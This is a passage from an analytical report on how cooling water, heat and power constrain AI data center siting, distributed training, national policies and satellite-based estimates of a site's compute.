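average change = (1/*M*) × Σ (shared parameters at the start − site's parameters now),

where *M* is the number of sites. A second optimizer uses this average to update the shared model. If the sites exchange results every 100 steps instead of every step, total traffic falls a hundredfold.

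The original method still made every site wait for the slowest, but Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that doesn't. A central program merges results once enough groups of chips have reported, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. The researchers simulated failures among 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. One tightly linked cluster did useful work 40% of the time, even when it could shrink to work around failures, while 16 independent groups did so 86% of the time. The design should also suit heat waves, because a site that slows down contributes less without delaying the others.

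The real experiments used thousands of chips and were far smaller than the simulation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in one of them, a model with 12 billion parameters was trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second and matched the quality of single-site training. The largest models have more than a hundred times as many parameters.

Companies have also trained large models across sites connected by faster links. Google trained Gemini 1 Ultra in several data centers, according to SemiAnalysis, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. In 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft has signed more than $10 billion of fiber deals to link its data centers.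 A developer can plan a training run for several sites, though Cruzes is right that it can't easily move a run once it has started.

A company can spread its compute across many sites, as Google has. Epoch AI's data include at least 17 of Google's own operating sites, with about 3.3 GW of IT power in total, more than twice as much as Colossus 2. The largest has only 453 MW. Google may have spread out for reasons unrelated to caps, and many of these sites also run services for users.

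Most of its rivals still prefer large campuses. A single site has fewer links that can fail, needs fewer sets of permits, and can run any training method, including future ones that need more communication. Epoch AI expects companies to get as much power as they can at each site and to split a cluster only when they must, mainly beyond 10 GW. The record size for a single site keeps doubling, which suggests that caps have not yet held back the leaders.

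Where caps do limit construction, power is usually the cause. US grid connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months, according to Epoch AI, while a cap on cooling water hardly affects a dry-cooled site. Developers may also be moving new projects abroad because of power. North America's share of proposed capacity at sites over 100 MW fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026), and the largest proposed sites would generate all their own power. But proposals are easy to announce, and the regional shares could change again within months.

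### Whether the cost of alternatives favors the richest companies

On land, almost every alternative to cooling water costs less than about 3% of the benchmark, or $1.1 billion for a gigawatt cluster. A company that can afford the other $38 billion can afford that too. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) forecasts that the 14 largest listed data center operators will invest close to $750 billion in 2026, up from a little under $450 billion in 2025. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The price of chips explains this concentration of ownership much better than the price of cooling does.

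Cooling can still put smaller companies at a disadvantage. Chillers cost roughly the same per megawatt at any size, but a new water main or treatment plant is a large fixed expense. A $100 million upgrade adds 0.3% to the cost of a 1 GW cluster and 5% to the cost of a 50 MW one. The smaller company can avoid the expense by choosing dry cooling, if it can get the extra power that requires.

Large companies have a clearer advantage in getting equipment. GE Vernova, one of the biggest turbine makers, says it has sold out through 2028. A company that reserved turbines years ahead can build a dry-cooled site in a hot place sooner than a rival with the same design but no reservation. Heat makes this advantage a little larger because hotter sites need more turbines.

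An AI developer doesn't have to own a site to train on it. The five largest sites belong to SpaceX, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic uses Amazon's New Carlisle and part of Colossus 2, and OpenAI uses Oracle's Abilene and shares Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta. Renting lets a developer without a construction business reach frontier scale, but the owner still controls the building.

### When one heat wave reaches several sites

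Risks are correlated when the same event can cause several failures. Suppose each of four sites has a 5% chance of having to reduce power on a given summer day. If the causes are unrelated, all four will reduce power together on about one summer day in 160,000. If the same heat waves force all four to reduce power on the same days, this happens on one summer day in 20, although the average loss is unchanged. Google's and Oracle's data centers in London both failed during the record heat of July 2022.

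Some sites that are counted separately share this risk. Epoch AI generally treats buildings more than about 10 kilometers apart as different sites, but the five operating sites it lists in Ohio are all around Columbus. Together they have 1.8 GW, more than Colossus 2. Sites can also share a river basin. Google has 711 MW at three sites around Omaha, near the Missouri River, where a long drought could reduce both the local water supply and the output of riverside power plants. Dry cooling would protect the sites from the water shortage but make them more dependent on those plants.

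The share of tracked capacity lost in a regional power cut is the region's share multiplied by the size of the cut. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, covers the Ohio and Virginia sites, New Carlisle, and a few smaller sites.

| Region where every site cuts load by 10% | Tracked IT power | Share of tracked power | Tracked capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis | 1.6 GW | 10% | 1.0% |
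| Texas | 1.7 GW | 11% | 1.1% |
| Columbus area | 1.8 GW | 11% | 1.1% |
| PJM grid | 4.0 GW | 26% | 2.6% |

These losses are small, and the loss of computing would be smaller still if operators slowed their chips instead of switching machines off.

The effect on a single company can be much larger. A 10% cut in Memphis would remove nearly 10% of SpaceX's tracked capacity, because almost all of it is there. The same cut across PJM would remove about 3.7% of Google's. If a training run is spread over four equal sites and one of them slows by 10%, the whole run slows by 10% if every site keeps the same share of the data, but by only 2.5% if the operator rebalances the work.

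Data centers may also have to cut their power use more than other customers. They already use over 20% of Virginia's electricity and could use 39 to 57% by 2030, according to Energy Central. If the state had to reduce its total load by 10% and made data centers absorb the whole cut, they would lose about half their power today. In 2030 they would lose 18 to 26%, because they would make up a larger share of the load.

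Spreading a cluster out reduces this risk only if the sites have different weather. Epoch AI's 23-site example reaches from Illinois to Georgia, and one large heat wave could cover most of that area. The design also relies on power plants that run mainly when demand is highest. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year, but the local grid may need its full output on a hot afternoon. The sites would then have to cut back at the same time. That may be acceptable if it is rare. Epoch AI cites a 2025 estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 GW to data centers if they reduced their load for about 22 hours a year (0.25% of the time).

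## Comparing how countries plan around water and heat

Governments can't change their climate, but they decide who may build, what rules apply to water and power, and what help developers get. Cruzes separates legal sovereignty, a state's formal authority over AI systems, from operational sovereignty, its ability to keep them running with the power, cooling and equipment it can obtain. Hardly any country has everything it needs, so a policy that overcomes one shortage usually makes the country depend on something else.

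| Place | Physical limit | Main policy | A leading site | Dependency accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Small water systems and long waits for grid connections | Faster federal permits, stricter states and towns | Colossus 2, 1,246 MW | On-site gas and local consent |
| China | Humid heat in the east, little water in the north | Move computing inland and cap PUE | Horinger, 170 MW | Huawei's chips |
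| Gulf states | Air near 50°C and almost no fresh water | Cheap energy and desalination | Abu Dhabi, 1 GW planned | US chip licenses and safety from attack |
| France | Warm, low rivers in summer | Sites with nuclear power | Fouju, 1.4 GW planned | River-cooled reactors and foreign money |
| Nordic countries | Limited surplus power | Hydropower and cold air | CoreWeave in Norway, 42 MW | Rain, snow and transmission lines |
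| Singapore and Johor | Humid heat and shared water | Rationing in Singapore, screening in Johor | Nusajaya in Johor, 473 MW | Each other, and imported chips |

### The United States

The US federal government has mostly tried to speed up construction. An executive order of July 2025 streamlined environmental and water permits for data centers, and in June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency declined to set national standards for them, according to Anderson and Stellato's *Thirst for Data*. Federal laws such as the Clean Water Act don't regulate how much water a site takes, according to E&E News' *States push to end secrecy over data center water use*. States and towns decide that, and a county can still refuse a project even if federal reviews are shortened. Another order, in December 2025, asked for a plan to override conflicting state laws on AI but excluded lawful state rules on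 data center infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth*.

State legislators have become less welcoming to data centers. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted 473 data center bills in Congress and the 2026 state legislatures. About 11% offered new or larger incentives, down from 32% in an earlier set of 308 bills. By the end of July, Congress had passed none of the 473 bills and states had adopted 47, including 16 that imposed new regulations and nine that cut existing incentives.

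Water accounts for a small part of this activity. In 2025, legislators in 13 states proposed at least 30 bills on data centers' water use, and only Minnesota and Maryland enacted any, according to Climate XChange's *Webinar recap data center water impacts* (2026). Utah, Florida and Idaho have since passed water laws.

Most of these laws require data centers to report their water use or conserve water, and none would stop a dry-cooled cluster. At least 90 days before construction begins, the operator of a large new data center in Utah must tell the local water provider how much water it expects to use. The state publishes each site's withdrawals every year, and the fine for failing to report is at most $100 a day. Florida requires a hearing before a large data center gets a water permit, and makes it use reclaimed water where a suitable supply reaches the property. When Idaho allocates new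 water rights, its law treats data centers' water use as contrary to the public interest. Anderson and Stellato note that this may have little effect because many data centers buy water that a city already has rights to.

Some laws also base their thresholds on annual or average water use, which can miss high demand on peak days. Minnesota's permit conditions apply above 100 million gallons a year, and Florida asks for a water conservation plan from applicants requesting an average of at least 100,000 gallons a day. Microsoft's planned campus in Wisconsin, with its peaking factor of about 30, would fall below both. A New Jersey bill awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026 would require operators to report their peak daily intake, which would be much more useful to a utility than an annual total.

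*Water and Datacenters* (Bean, 2026) describes a stricter approach that Colorado's legislature rejected, a limit of 0.4 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. The limit would have ruled out cooling towers that run all year but allowed the coolers with the highest peaking factors, those that evaporate water only on hot days.

Some local governments have gone further than their states. In Arizona, Marana bans the use of municipal drinking water for cooling, and Chandler caps data centers' water use per square foot, according to ArentFox Schiff's *When the Well Runs Dry*. In New Mexico, Bean reports, Bernalillo County wants publicly funded projects to offset all the water they use on site, while Santa Fe and Socorro counties have adopted one-year moratoriums. A moratorium stops even dry-cooled projects, which could still go ahead under a ban on cooling with drinking water.

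By early 2026, legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 11 states, and dozens of cities and counties had adopted moratoriums, according to the Water Foundation. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause, which the governor vetoed. Maine is cool and wet, so a shortage of cooling water is unlikely to explain the vote.

The local votes of November 3, 2026 show the same pattern. Voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*). They approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding, and at least 21 were in Ohio, which has plenty of water.

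Only one of the measures Bonatesta describes sets a limit on water. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A 20 MW site with cooling towers would take in only about 250,000 gallons a day, so a data center would nearly always reach the power threshold first.

Reports of voters' motives agree with the wording of the measures, though they are weaker evidence than an exit poll. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes utility costs and pollution, and mentions water depletion as one of several environmental problems. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility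 bills and data centers almost every time he knocked on a door.

| US measure | Main ground |
|---|---|
| Laws in Utah and Idaho, and the water rules in Minnesota and Florida | Water |
| Marana's ban and Chandler's cap | Water |
| White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Power bills |
| Ballot measures of November 3, 2026 | Mostly power bills, pollution, land use and local control |
| Local moratoriums | Mixed, with water among the reasons |
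| Federal moratorium bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez | AI safety, jobs and local harm |
| Federal permitting orders | Faster construction |

Together, these pressures increase a developer's risk of delay. Dry cooling can ease objections about water use but worsen those about air pollution, because a dry-cooled site needs more electricity and may need its own gas turbines. Opposition may also spread to states that have welcomed data centers. Texas has more large AI sites than any other state, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). She has not yet taken office, but a pause in Texas would affect more capacity than all the small-town bans combined.

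### China moves computing inland

China's rich eastern cities are hot and humid in summer and have little spare land or power. The north and west have cold winters, cheap land, coal, wind and sunshine, but in many places little water. In 2022 the government launched a program called East Data, West Compute to serve more of the east's demand from inland data centers. It named eight national hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. According to *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), the program aimed to raise national computing capacity to 300 exaFLOPS (300 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in 2025.

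The program's best-known efficiency rule covers electricity. A 2024 plan requires new projects in the national hubs to have a PUE of no more than 1.2. Evaporative cooling makes that limit easier to meet but uses water, and an estimated 72% of the country's capacity is already in water-scarce regions. Sites in the cold north can comply without evaporating any water. If electrical losses add 7%, dry coolers 4.5%, and chillers 22% for a fifth of the year, a site's average PUE is about 1.16. In the subtropical south, chillers would run for most of the year and the same design would exceed the limit.

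Not all of China's large AI clusters have moved inland. Cottier considers two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia. One is also in Inner Mongolia, and the other is in Wuhu, in the humid Yangtze valley. According to a report in a state newspaper, *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a domestic cluster with 100,000 AI cards began operating in Zhengzhou, in central China, in the summer of 2026. The eastern sites are closer to customers and engineers, but cooling chips there takes more electricity.

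### What explains the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023 and opened the first AI building in June 2025. By August 2026, three AI buildings were running, with 170 MW of IT power and a capital cost of $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). They hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together, these chips are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

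The widely quoted figure of 7% compares this with Colossus 2 as it stood in the summer.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2, summer 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 476 | 1,175 | 2.5 |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14 |

The difference in chips directly explains the factor of 2.5. Huawei's 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times. The Nvidia chips also do more computation per watt.

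The site does not explain the other factor, 5.6. Cottier estimates from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images that four finished AI buildings at Horinger could support 286 MW of computers. Epoch AI puts their IT power at only 216 MW once the fourth opens, because about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly in use. About a quarter of the cooling capacity is therefore unused.

Huawei also lacks the chips to fill a much larger campus. It had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. If all of them had gone to Horinger, the site would have had about 690,000 H100-equivalents, 62% as many as Colossus 2. Horinger received about 11% of the chips, and other customers needed the rest. Limited chip supply is enough to explain why China has no site as large as Colossus 2, regardless of local weather.

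On this evidence, site conditions account for little of the gap. Slower construction may account for some of it. Horinger took 20 months from land clearing to its first working AI building, while Colossus 2 took about eight months to reach its first cluster. But xAI started next to an existing building, and Huawei had less reason to hurry because it didn't have enough chips.

Less efficient chips make water and power harder to provide. At its present efficiency, Horinger would need about 2,330 MW of IT power to match Colossus 2's summer capacity. The campus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. If towers removed all the heat, they would evaporate about 84 million liters on a hot day, compared with 34 million for the same computing on Nvidia's chips. Export controls on chips can therefore make a manageable water demand serious, but only after China has made enough chips to fill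 such a site.

By late October, Colossus 2 had grown by about a third, reducing Horinger's share to 5.5%. The fourth building, which Epoch AI expects to open in late December, would raise it back to about 7%. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Power would double, but computing would grow only 74%, because by these estimates Huawei's next generation of chips does less 8-bit work per megawatt.

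Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that China's vast expansion of electricity generation could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Extra power lets China run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. One reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, after which the performance of each chip becomes the bigger problem for Huawei. If Huawei overcame both problems, power and water in northern China would matter far more than they do now.

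### The Gulf states

On summer afternoons in the Gulf, the air can be too hot for even warm-water cooling to work without chillers. In air at 46°C, a dry cooler with a 5°C approach can cool the liquid from Nvidia's Rubin servers only from 55°C to 51°C, and chillers have to cool it by another 6°C. For a gigawatt cluster, the chillers would need about 130 MW of power at their usual efficiency and perhaps 200 MW in such heat. When the air reaches 50°C, the dry cooler has no effect and the chillers must remove all the heat.

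Evaporative cooling would still help in the Gulf. On a humid coast with a wet-bulb temperature of 31°C, a cooling tower supplies water at about 35°C, which is cool enough for Nvidia's Rubin systems without a chiller. The region has almost no rivers, so the water would have to be desalinated, which takes little electricity. Gulf states already run large desalination plants for their cities, and cheap gas and solar power make both cooling towers and chillers affordable.

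The United Arab Emirates has used these advantages to attract American companies. In May 2025, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a 1 GW Stargate site in Abu Dhabi with Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. They planned to open the first 200 MW in 2026. The site is part of a planned 5 GW campus.

The Carnegie Endowment's country ranking, which puts the UAE first, doesn't account for the risk of war. On March 1, 2026, during the conflict with Iran, drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions. Work on a training cluster can't be moved this way, because the cluster's chips are all in one place.

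A rough calculation can compare this risk with the cost of heat. In the Carnegie model, a hot climate costs a 100 MW site $60 million, about a ninth as much as a one-year delay. If a year offline cost as much as a year's delay, an 11% chance of losing a year during the site's lifetime would have the same expected cost as the heat. Rebuilding a destroyed site would cost about $3.8 billion at Epoch AI's benchmark, so a 1.6% chance of destruction would also match the cost of heat. Nobody can estimate such probabilities well, but much lower ones would be hard to justify after March 2026.

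Cooling equipment is also difficult to protect from attack. Dry coolers and cooling towers have to stand in the open air, and a site with concrete walls still shuts down if it loses them. A site that relies on desalinated water also depends on a coastal plant and a pipeline that could be attacked, though it could keep several days' supply in tanks. Air-cooled chillers may therefore be worth their extra electricity in the Gulf, for security as well as to save water.

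Gulf states also depend on the United States, because the most capable chips are American and exporting them to the Gulf requires US approval. A host government has full legal authority over the data centers on its territory, but it may not be able to fill or expand them without another state's permission.

### France and the European Union

Unlike most countries, France has a large surplus of low-carbon electricity from reactors that are already running. In February 2025, the state utility EDF offered developers four sites on its own land, with about 2 GW of grid connections in total. EDF expected the sites to save developers several years because they were already industrial and close to high-capacity power lines. Investors led by the Emirati fund MGX, with Mistral, Nvidia and the French public bank Bpifrance, then announced a 1.4 GW campus at Fouju, southeast of Paris, to begin operating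 in 2028.

France had an average of about 10 GW available to export during the heat of summer 2026, even with the reactor cuts. Data centers using all 2 GW at EDF's four sites would have taken about a fifth of that.

France's plan would give it quick access to power, but its clusters would depend on rivers in bad summers, on Emirati money at Fouju, and on American chips. So far, France has far more planned capacity than operating capacity.

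EU rules require more disclosure about water use than most American rules do. Under the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, every data center with at least 500 kW of IT power must report each year to a European database. That threshold is 1/2,000 the power of a gigawatt cluster. The report covers total water, drinking water, electricity, reused heat, PUE and WUE.

The figures reported under the rules are annual, so they don't show whether a town can supply a site on the hottest day of the year. The Commission publishes totals for whole countries and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential, so residents can't use the database to check a nearby project. Utah's rules cover far fewer operators and carry very small fines, but the state publishes each site's withdrawals.

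### The Nordic countries

Cooling is easy in most of Norway, Sweden and Finland. In the far north, dry coolers can handle liquid-cooled chips, including older ones, without refrigeration nearly all year. On the Finnish coast, Google has cooled its Hamina data center since 2011 with seawater drawn through a tunnel that once served a paper mill.

Electricity supply limits how much compute Norway can host. The country generates around 150 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a typical year, about nine tenths of it from dams, and has recently exported a net 10 to 20 TWh a year. A gigawatt of computers running at full load with a PUE of 1.1 would use 9.6 TWh a year. One or two such clusters could use up the entire surplus, which would probably raise household bills. A dry year can reduce hydropower by tens of terawatt-hours, which would turn a surplus into a need for imports.

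Northern Norway often has surplus power that lines to the south can't carry, so electricity there is cheap. This is why OpenAI, the British company Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker chose a place near Narvik for the 230 MW site they announced in July 2025. A local surplus can supply one such site without much effect elsewhere, but several would need new dams, wind farms or lines, which Norwegians often oppose.

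### Singapore and Johor

Singapore's record high is 37°C, which is mild by desert standards. In that air, a dry cooler with a 5°C approach would supply liquid at 42°C, and a heat exchanger with a 3°C approach would then deliver liquid to the chips at 45°C, exactly the temperature Rubin accepts. With generously sized equipment, a site near the equator could in principle run all year without chillers or evaporation. Older chips are much harder to cool there, because the air is too warm for dry coolers and too humid for cooling towers to help much.

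In Singapore, land and power limit data centers more than heat does. The government paused new data centers from 2019 to 2022, when existing ones used about 7% of the country's electricity. In 2023 it allocated about 80 MW to four applicants, chosen partly for efficiency, and in 2024 it promised at least 300 MW more. Together these are smaller than the 473 MW site at Nusajaya, across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor.

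Johor became the region's main alternative because it has land, a larger grid and a short fiber connection to Singapore. Water soon became a problem. A site the size of Nusajaya would take in about 23 million liters a day at full load if it used cooling towers. In November 2025, Johor officials said they had stopped approving data centers in the two lowest reliability tiers, each of which they said could use up to 50 million liters a day. The tiers describe backup equipment, not cooling, so a limit on liters per kilowatt-hour or on peak intake would have been a more reliable way to select water-efficient projects.

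The two governments also share the Johor River. A 1962 agreement lets Singapore draw up to 250 million imperial gallons (about 1,140 million liters) a day from it until 2061. A gigawatt of tower-cooled computers in Johor would need about 4% of that amount. Singapore has moved some of the demand for land and power abroad, but the cooling water may come from the same river basin, which another government controls. Johor, for its part, depends on foreign tenants and American chips.

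### Whether cool, wet countries hold a lasting advantage

A cool climate saves money, mainly where a site can't get a larger power connection, but several cool, wet countries host less data center capacity than their climate would allow. Akinade and colleagues report that Ireland and the Netherlands have imposed data center moratoriums, citing pressure on both water and energy. In Ireland, the binding limit is energy. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024 (about 7 TWh), and a forecast put their share at 32% by 2026. Adding a one-gigawatt cluster running at full load would more than double the 2024 amount.

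The climate advantage of cold countries may also shrink. If later chips keep accepting cooling liquid at 45°C, dry coolers will work nearly as well in Singapore as in Oslo, and only deserts will still need chillers. If chipmakers return to 30°C liquid to cool more powerful chips, cold countries will keep their advantage and water will remain valuable in hot ones. In either case, cool countries with spare power would be the strongest hosts, though more because of their power than their weather.

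### Whether hot, dry countries can buy their way past the limits

Hot, dry places can afford cooling, since neither chillers nor desalinated water adds more than about 3% to the cost of a cluster. The developer in Abilene, West Texas, has already paid for chillers, and the UAE has enough money and energy to do the same at higher temperatures.

Money does less to reduce the dependencies that come with such a site. A Gulf state can order chillers from several countries, but it needs one government's permission to import the best chips. It can add air defenses, but its data centers will still be within range of its neighbors' weapons. Inner Mongolia, by contrast, has cold air and plenty of power but too few chips, and China hasn't been able to fix that shortage by spending more.

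Whether the claim holds also depends on the hot, dry country in question. A government without cheap energy would have to build both the power plants and the extra capacity for cooling, often on a grid that already can't supply its citizens reliably in summer.

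## Estimating and verifying compute from its cooling, heat and water use

Governments and companies rarely publish how much compute a site holds, but every cluster has to shed its heat outdoors. An analyst can count the cooling equipment in a satellite image, use the count to estimate how much power the computers draw, and convert that into H100-equivalents. Parties to an agreement on AI could use the same evidence to check on each other, although this method works much better for large sites than for small ones.

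### From a satellite image to an estimate of compute

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and social media. Its researchers learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times, for example. They searched images of Madison County for a large patch of cleared land and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

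A data center can look like a factory or a warehouse from above, so researchers look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation close together. The Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Substations are harder to spot in China and the United Arab Emirates, where they are often indoors.

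The analyst then identifies the type of cooling. Cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small ones. Counting the small fans takes an image in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates how much heat a unit can shed from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas turn the result into power:

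IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscale companies such as Google and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

To estimate the number of chips at a site, the researchers divide its IT power by the power of one chip and by a factor for the rest of the hardware (1.74 for Nvidia's GB200 system). If they don't know which chips the site has, they infer the type from what the site's owner was buying, assuming that chips enter service one quarter after they are sold.

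Suppose an analyst counts 100 chillers that can each shed 1.65 MW, about the rating Epoch AI gives those at Colossus 2. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, the IT power is 150 MW. If each chip draws 1.2 kW, the site can run about 72,000 chips. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that makes 180,000 H100-equivalents.

Finally, the researchers check the estimate against documents such as air permits, which list backup generators. The generators' total capacity often matches a site's peak load, but this check is becoming less reliable because many of the largest AI sites don't have enough backup power to run at full load.

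### Google's site in Omaha

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model gives the towers a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document states their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton," or 4,396 watts, so

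144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 212 MW.

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit gives a flow of water, not an amount of heat. The convention assumes that the tower cools the water by 10°F (5.6°C). If the towers cooled it by 8°C, the same flow would carry 305 MW. The match therefore shows that the model can reproduce a tower's standard rating, which may differ from the heat it removes in use. The flow is also a poor measure of water consumption, because the same water keeps circulating and, at 212 MW, only about 1% of it would evaporate on each pass.

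Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates each building's IT power at 79 MW, less than half of what 210.5 MW of cooling could support. Google may have installed spare cooling towers, or the buildings may also hold ordinary servers. Either way, the permit supports the cooling capacity estimate but not the IT power estimate.

Compute estimates depend even more on the type of chip than on the power. Epoch AI assigns 79 MW to every building at Omaha, finished or planned, but expects the later ones to hold far more compute.

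| Building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,100 |

If the projections are right, the fifth building will have ten times the compute of the first with the same IT power. An analyst who measured a building's heat perfectly but guessed the wrong chip generation could still misestimate its compute by a factor of two or more.

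### How accurate the estimates are

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be up to twice the model's estimate, or as little as half, depending on how the operator runs it. Local climate is one reason for this range. A dry cooler sheds heat roughly in proportion to how much hotter the incoming liquid is than the outdoor air. Liquid entering at 55°C is 15 degrees hotter than air at 40°C and 30 degrees hotter than air at 25°C. The same cooler can therefore shed twice as much heat in the cooler climate, and an analyst who applied a desert site's rating to a Finnish site would underestimate its capacity by half.

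Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned a site's true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference value, such as a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. However, the researchers adjusted the model partly to fit these reference values, so it may do worse on new sites. It is safer to rely on their broader estimate that a figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.

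Independent evidence can narrow the range. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building, based on sources such as the substations, cooling equipment, gas turbines and number of chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. For the eight buildings together, that range is 1,112 to 1,520 MW, so reasonable estimates can differ by about 400 MW even for a well-documented site.

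Some of the checks are less independent than they look. Epoch AI infers which chips xAI owns partly from its study of xAI's data centers, so those figures can't confirm what the data centers contain. The researchers say they use only the independent parts of the ownership data.

Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment can cause a bigger error than miscounting the units. Epoch AI's model for cooling towers gave 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, but the equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers. These have large fans like a tower's but shed much less heat per fan because they evaporate no water. The error was noticeable because 1.5 GW was implausible for a building of that size, but a smaller error might have been missed.

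The method also fails when the cooling equipment isn't visible. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover this design, which is a significant gap because Amazon owns the second-largest known AI site. For such buildings, analysts have to rely on generators, substations, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as racks use more power.

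On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because total chip sales are uncertain. Compute missing from the database isn't necessarily secret, because Epoch AI prioritizes large sites that opened in 2024 or later and doesn't cover many sites below 100 MW.

Epoch AI cut its published estimate for Huawei's Horinger site on November 6, 2026, from 184 to 170 MW and from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to its *AI data centers updates*. A revision of 8 or 9% hardly affects a comparison with Colossus 2, but it could change whether a site is judged to comply with a legal limit.

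### Testing what companies claim

Satellite images are especially useful for testing exaggerated claims. In January 2026, Elon Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI found only about 350 MW of cooling capacity there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. xAI was advertising 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would need roughly 1,200 MW at about 2.2 kW of IT power each. Even if the true cooling capacity were twice Epoch's estimate, it would be only 700 MW, too little for Musk's claim to be right.

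Outside estimates of the site have held up well. *xAI's Colossus 2*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, counted 119 chillers in August 2025 and estimated that they could remove about 200 MW of heat. SpaceX, which now owns the site, later reported in a stock market filing that the first cluster had about 110,000 chips and 210 MW of "compute power." Epoch AI takes this to mean servers alone and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power. Either the early estimate was about 16% too low, or xAI added chillers before the cluster opened.

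By June 2026, Epoch AI had three kinds of evidence for a much larger site. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the turbines about 900 MW. The company's filing indicated 946 MW, which Epoch AI adopted.

Forecasts have been less accurate than counts. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass a gigawatt of total power in February 2026. Assuming a peak PUE of 1.35, its total power was about 660 MW in early April and 1,280 MW in mid-June. Epoch AI also expected Meta's Prometheus to pass a gigawatt in May. In a recent ranking, it still had 676 MW of IT power, which is less than a gigawatt of total power even at a peak PUE of 1.4.

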